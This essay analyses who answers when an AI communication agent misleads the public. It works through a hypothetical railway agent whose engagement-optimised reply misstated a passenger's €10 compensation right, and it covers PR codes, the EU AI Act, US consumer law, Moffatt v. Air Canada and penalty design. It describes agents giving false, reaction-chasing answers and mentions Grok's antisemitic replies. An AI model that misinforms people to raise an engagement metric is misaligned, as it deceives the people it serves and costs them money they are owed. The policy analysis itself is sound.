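IPRA's Gold Paper has the strictest wording on approval. It says AI should not take actions "without both human oversight and a verification of the suggested courses of action". Taken literally, this would prohibit the rail agent from answering anyone by itself. PRSA's guide is harder to apply because it advises practitioners to reject a vendor whose platform replaces professional judgement, but also acknowledges that agents already handle real-time exchanges faster than human teams can react. ESA-22, as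 Bagdade and Skogrand summarise it, gives the organisation more discretion. A railway could decide that compensation questions are routine and need no approval, in which case the false reply would not have broken any approval rule.

PRSA's guide treats disclosure as a continuum. If AI only supports a writer's thinking and a person meaningfully shapes the result, a label may be unnecessary. The rail agent is at the other end, so its replies would need a label under PRSA's guide as well as IPRA's rules. However, the passenger would not learn from a label such as "AI-generated" that software had picked the reply for its engagement score. The Global Alliance's phrase "when and how AI is involved" could perhaps cover that information.

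All these bodies agree that a person has to answer for what the AI does. "AI is not a moral agent," said Michael Cherenson, a panellist in a webinar summarised by PRSA (2026), and responsibility stays with the professional. PRSA's general code, reproduced in its *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*, predates AI agents, but one of its examples of misconduct is a member who hands questionable work to a non-member to avoid the obligations of membership. An agent is also a non-member, so by analogy a press officer could not escape the code by leaving awkward replies to software.

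It is less clear which person should answer. The Global Alliance holds professionals and their organisations responsible for AI-generated work "when duly empowered". A press officer who had no say over the agent's engagement score could reasonably argue that they were not empowered. The Abuja Declaration addresses this by requiring organisations to name the person who signs off. Downs contrasts this requirement with merely having a human in the loop. For the rail agent, it would be most useful to name the manager who approved the engagement score, rather than whoever was on duty when the passenger wrote.

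Gold Paper 19 would forbid using generative AI to create content that will "purposely mislead", but nobody at the railway meant to mislead the passenger. IPRA's 2023 guidelines cover her case better because they also require practitioners to correct accidental misinformation promptly. PRSA's code includes a similar duty. Neither sets a deadline, and a correction may be no use to the passenger if it arrives after she has thrown away her ticket.

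Downs lists ten principles in the Abuja Declaration, while KBC's *PR professionals call for regulation, ethical standards as misinformation erodes public trust* reports twelve. According to KBC, the declaration challenges media organisations and digital platforms to put accountability before engagement. The railway faces the same problem of putting accountability first, although it is neither a media organisation nor a platform.

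### How the codes are enforced

PRSA's code states that "emphasis on enforcement of the Code has been eliminated". The board can still expel or bar someone if a government agency has sanctioned them, or a court has convicted them, over conduct that breaks the code, so expulsion adds little to the law. PRSA says it is a voluntary body with no government authority to impose penalties. Its advisories are weaker still, since it issues them for information only.

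The Global Alliance's members are organisations, which agree to the AI principles when they renew their membership. However, its *Ethics Guidelines* leave each member to enforce the general code, and many prefer education to enforcement. Gold Paper 19 proposes ten roles for IPRA, including training, toolkits and public awareness campaigns, but none involves hearing complaints or imposing penalties.

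The Global Alliance's 2025 definition of responsible AI had AI supporting human judgement without replacing it. The November 2026 revision, *Responsible AI Principles for the PR and Communication Profession* (2026), puts human judgement and accountability "at the forefront of AI decisions" and adds traceability, which would require something like the rail agent's log. The Global Alliance describes this as a move from responsible use to responsible leadership. The revision gives communicators a larger role but does not by itself create any penalty.

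The Abuja Declaration's tenth principle is to give standards real consequences. Downs found this awkward in an unregulated profession, and the declaration's lead author knew it would be contentious. KBC reports that the declaration calls for sanctions against practitioners who deliberately spread falsehoods. This would not cover an accidental error about compensation either. According to Aborisade (2026), in *WPRF 2026*, Emmanuel Dandaura, vice-president of the Nigerian Institute of Public Relations, warned at the forum that presenting the declaration was not an achievement in itself. The forum also produced a framework for evaluating the declaration's implementation.

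Nigeria and Zambia go further and already regulate public relations by statute, The Media Online (2026) reports. A separate declaration for Africa is meant to complement such laws, and it draws on the experience of professional bodies that moved "from voluntary association to statutory recognition", according to Global Alliance's *Africa declares a new standard for its communications profession*.

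Even a strictly enforced PR code would bind only members of PR associations. In the Global Alliance's survey, IT was the department most often responsible for ethical AI. If the railway's software engineers set up the agent and none of them belongs to a PR association, no professional body can discipline anyone for the false reply.

### European rules on disclosure

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to companies whether or not they belong to a professional body. Its Article 50 on transparency has applied since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postponed other parts of the Act but left Article 50 largely unchanged, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the transparency duties apply whatever a system's risk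 class, so being low-risk does not exempt a publicity agent.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A railway that builds an agent on a rented language model can be both. Three of Article 50's duties matter for public communication:

- **Talking to people.** The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives customer service chatbots as an example.
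- **Marking output.** Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can read. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).
- **Informing the public.** A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it.

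Under an exception to the last duty, the deployer needs no label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This gives operators a reason to use reviewers, but also to claim review that hardly took place. Article 50 itself does not specify how long a reviewer must look or what they must check. An employee who approves a strike notice every few seconds might exempt the railway from labelling without catching any errors.

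Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that enforcement began on the same day as the duties. But a company can comply fully with Article 50 and still publish falsehoods. If the rail agent had introduced itself as an AI and marked its text correctly, the statement about compensation would still have been wrong.

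### Manipulation and human oversight in the AI Act

Article 5 prohibits some AI practices outright, including the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The authorities need not prove that the company intended to distort behaviour, because a distorting effect can be enough. Engaging in any of the prohibited practices carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

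The false reply probably falls well short of this. A passenger who doesn't claim €10 because of it has made a worse decision, but €10 is hard to call significant harm. An agent that learned to talk stranded people out of looking for medical help would be a much stronger case. An engagement target is more likely to produce many small distortions, which fall between these two cases. Because the article covers harm to groups, it could be argued that small losses add up, but the word "purposefully" would still be a difficulty if the agent had drifted towards whatever got reactions.

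Article 14, the Act's main rule on human oversight, requires providers to design a system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble much of what researchers on human review recommend, but they apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public services, but not publicity or ordinary customer service, so most communication agents, including the railway's, fall outside Article 14.

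Voting is the main exception. Annex III of the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. In a regional referendum on rail funding, for example, this would cover an agent that answered voters' questions in order to win a yes vote. It would not cover software that only planned the campaign's leaflet routes, because the Act excludes organisational tools whose output voters never see. An agent lobbying for a fare rise would also fall outside the category if the rise was not going to a public vote.

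Most high-risk duties, including human oversight under Article 14, won't apply until December 2027, so that article doesn't bind campaigns run before then. The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025.

### American rules on deception and bots

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but older consumer law covers false statements, including those written by software. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a material point, meaning one likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a business can't defend itself by saying that software wrote the statement or that nobody meant to deceive.

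Enforcement of Section 5 is limited. Consumers can't sue under it, though many states have similar laws that let them. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the commission could not use its usual court procedure to recover consumers' money. The statute also exempts many common carriers, which could include a railway, so it matters more for the hotel beside the station than for the railway itself.

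A more specific FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones attributed to people who don't exist. It also prohibits buying fake signs of social media influence, such as bot-generated followers or views, to misrepresent a business's importance. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. A company that bought a swarm of fake passenger accounts to praise it would risk penalties under both parts. The rule doesn't cover the false reply about compensation, which is neither a review nor a fake sign of influence.

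State laws deal with disclosure. California's bot law, as passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A bot that discloses what it is doesn't break this law. Because the conditions are so narrow, an undisclosed agent that gives an honest but mistaken answer would probably be legal too. Maine's simpler 2025 law prohibits a business from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless the business clearly tells the consumer otherwise.

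Under Utah's 2024 law, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement. This is the legal version of Bagdade and Skogrand's rule that "the AI" can't be the answer to who is responsible.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Air Canada has already tried that defence. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on the same website that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

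In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had negligently made an untrue statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it a remarkable submission. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

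Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was on a linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. On that reasoning, a railway could not excuse its agent's wrong reply by pointing to an accurate page on compensation.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, and it concerned a paying customer who had asked a question and received an answer. The passenger with the late train is in much the same position, but a court might be less willing to find that the railway owed a duty of care to each of the other people who read the agent's public reply. Moffatt also had a screenshot, while someone who only remembers a reply that the railway has since deleted would have trouble proving it existed.

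### Who answers for the false reply

**The railway's** first duty is to pay. The passenger still has a legal right to her €10 even though the agent misdescribed it, and she can claim the money if she learns that she is entitled to it. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices also bars companies from misleading consumers about their rights. In 2015, in a case about the Hungarian cable company UPC, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong information given to a single customer can break this rule, even if the mistake was unintentional and the customer could have found the right answer elsewhere. The railway is therefore in a weak legal position. It is also the party best able to prevent a repeat, because it chose the metric and let the agent publish without anyone checking the text.

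If a PR agency set up the agent and runs it for the railway, the agency could also be liable, because the directive covers anyone acting on a trader's behalf. If the agency sells the agent under its own name, it is also the provider under the AI Act and must build the disclosure into it. In the United States, the FTC can pursue agencies that take part in a deception they knew or should have known about. A contract can settle whether the railway or the agency bears the cost, but the passenger has not signed it and can still claim from the railway. The contract should state who approved the engagement score, since the two companies would argue about that.

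The model provider must tell businesses that build on its language model what the model can and can't do. It doesn't have to guarantee that everything the model writes about Hungarian billing or European trains is true. In this case it also has a good defence if the log contains nine other drafts with the correct rule, because the model mostly got it right and the railway's software selected the one wrong draft. If all ten drafts were wrong, the error probably came from the model or from the facts the railway supplied.

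In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission issued an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from almost no input, on the theory that it had given users the means to deceive. The commission set the order aside in December 2025. A company that only supplies a general tool is therefore less likely to be held responsible for its customers' falsehoods in the United States than it seemed in 2024.

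Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform is generally not liable for illegal content posted by users until it knows about that content. It must let people report illegal content but has no general duty to monitor every post. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the wider risks their systems create, including risks from ranking. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms more broadly from liability for what others post. The platform will therefore rarely have to answer for the rail agent's reply, even if its ranking led the agent to produce short, confident statements. Grok is a harder case because xAI also owned the platform and could not easily describe the antisemitic replies as somebody else's content.

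### The case for stricter duties

The false reply may be profitable. Suppose 500 passengers on the late train would have claimed €10 each but don't after seeing the reply. The railway keeps €5,000, or €4,950 if five of them check the rule, complain and are paid. Moffatt pursued a claim over several hundred dollars, but few people would do the same for €10.

A fine can remove the gain only if it makes up for all the cases that nobody discovers. If *q* is the chance that a regulator finds and punishes the false reply, the fine *F* has to satisfy

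*q* × *F* ≥ 4,950

With a one in 50 chance, that means about €250,000. If a regulator fined the railway only what it gained, the railway would still profit, on average, from publishing the error. The figures are invented, but the example is a strong argument for penalties that exceed individual losses, or for collective claims on behalf of all 500 passengers.

Another option is strict liability, under which the operator pays for the harm from a false reply even if it took reasonable care. In the earlier example of the unchecked answer, speed was worth one point to the railway, an error lost the railway ten points and passengers thirty, and 5% of answers were wrong. The railway had no reason to check because its expected loss was half a point, less than the point it gained from speed. If it also had to cover the passengers' loss, its expected loss would be two points and checking would be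 worthwhile. The law would not have to specify how the railway should check, which suits a technology that changes every few months.

### Cost, speech and speed

Cost is a fair objection to rules that require a particular procedure. A national railway can pay people to read replies all day, but a heritage line run by volunteers can't, so a uniform duty might leave it with no agent and slower answers. Some duties need little money or time, though. At PRSA's webinar, the communications professor Holly Kathleen Hall suggested that organisations start by auditing which AI tools they use and what problems these cause. Naming the person who approved the agent's goal takes only a few minutes, but that person could get the blame without having had the power to change anything, a danger Green identified in government.

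In the United States, free speech objections are stronger for political messages than for commercial ones. American courts don't protect false or misleading commercial claims, so a penalty for misinforming customers about refunds raises few constitutional problems. But the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) it refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. A law that made every automated political account name its sponsor and prove its claims would therefore face serious challenges. The EU, however, asks for more oversight of political messages than of any other kind.

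Licensing communicators makes the same worry more serious. According to KBC, the Abuja Declaration calls for regulation of public relations and for governments to protect freedom of expression. These aims can conflict, because a government that licenses communicators can revoke the licence of one who embarrasses it. Penalising statements that are proven false carries less of this risk than requiring a licence to speak.

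The last objection is that nobody can control an agent in real time. This is convincing against a rule like Gold Paper 19's, which requires someone to verify each action beforehand, because an agent that must wait for a person cannot answer instantly. It is much less convincing against duties to test the agent before launch, keep its log, stop it quickly and correct its errors, because these don't delay ordinary replies. Arik Karani, president of the African Public Relations Association, told the Abuja forum that speed is essential but accuracy matters more, Aborisade reports.

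The false reply about compensation didn't involve that choice, since software could have compared the draft with the 60-minute rule in a fraction of a second. When an answer isn't known yet, a law could still require the agent to say so.
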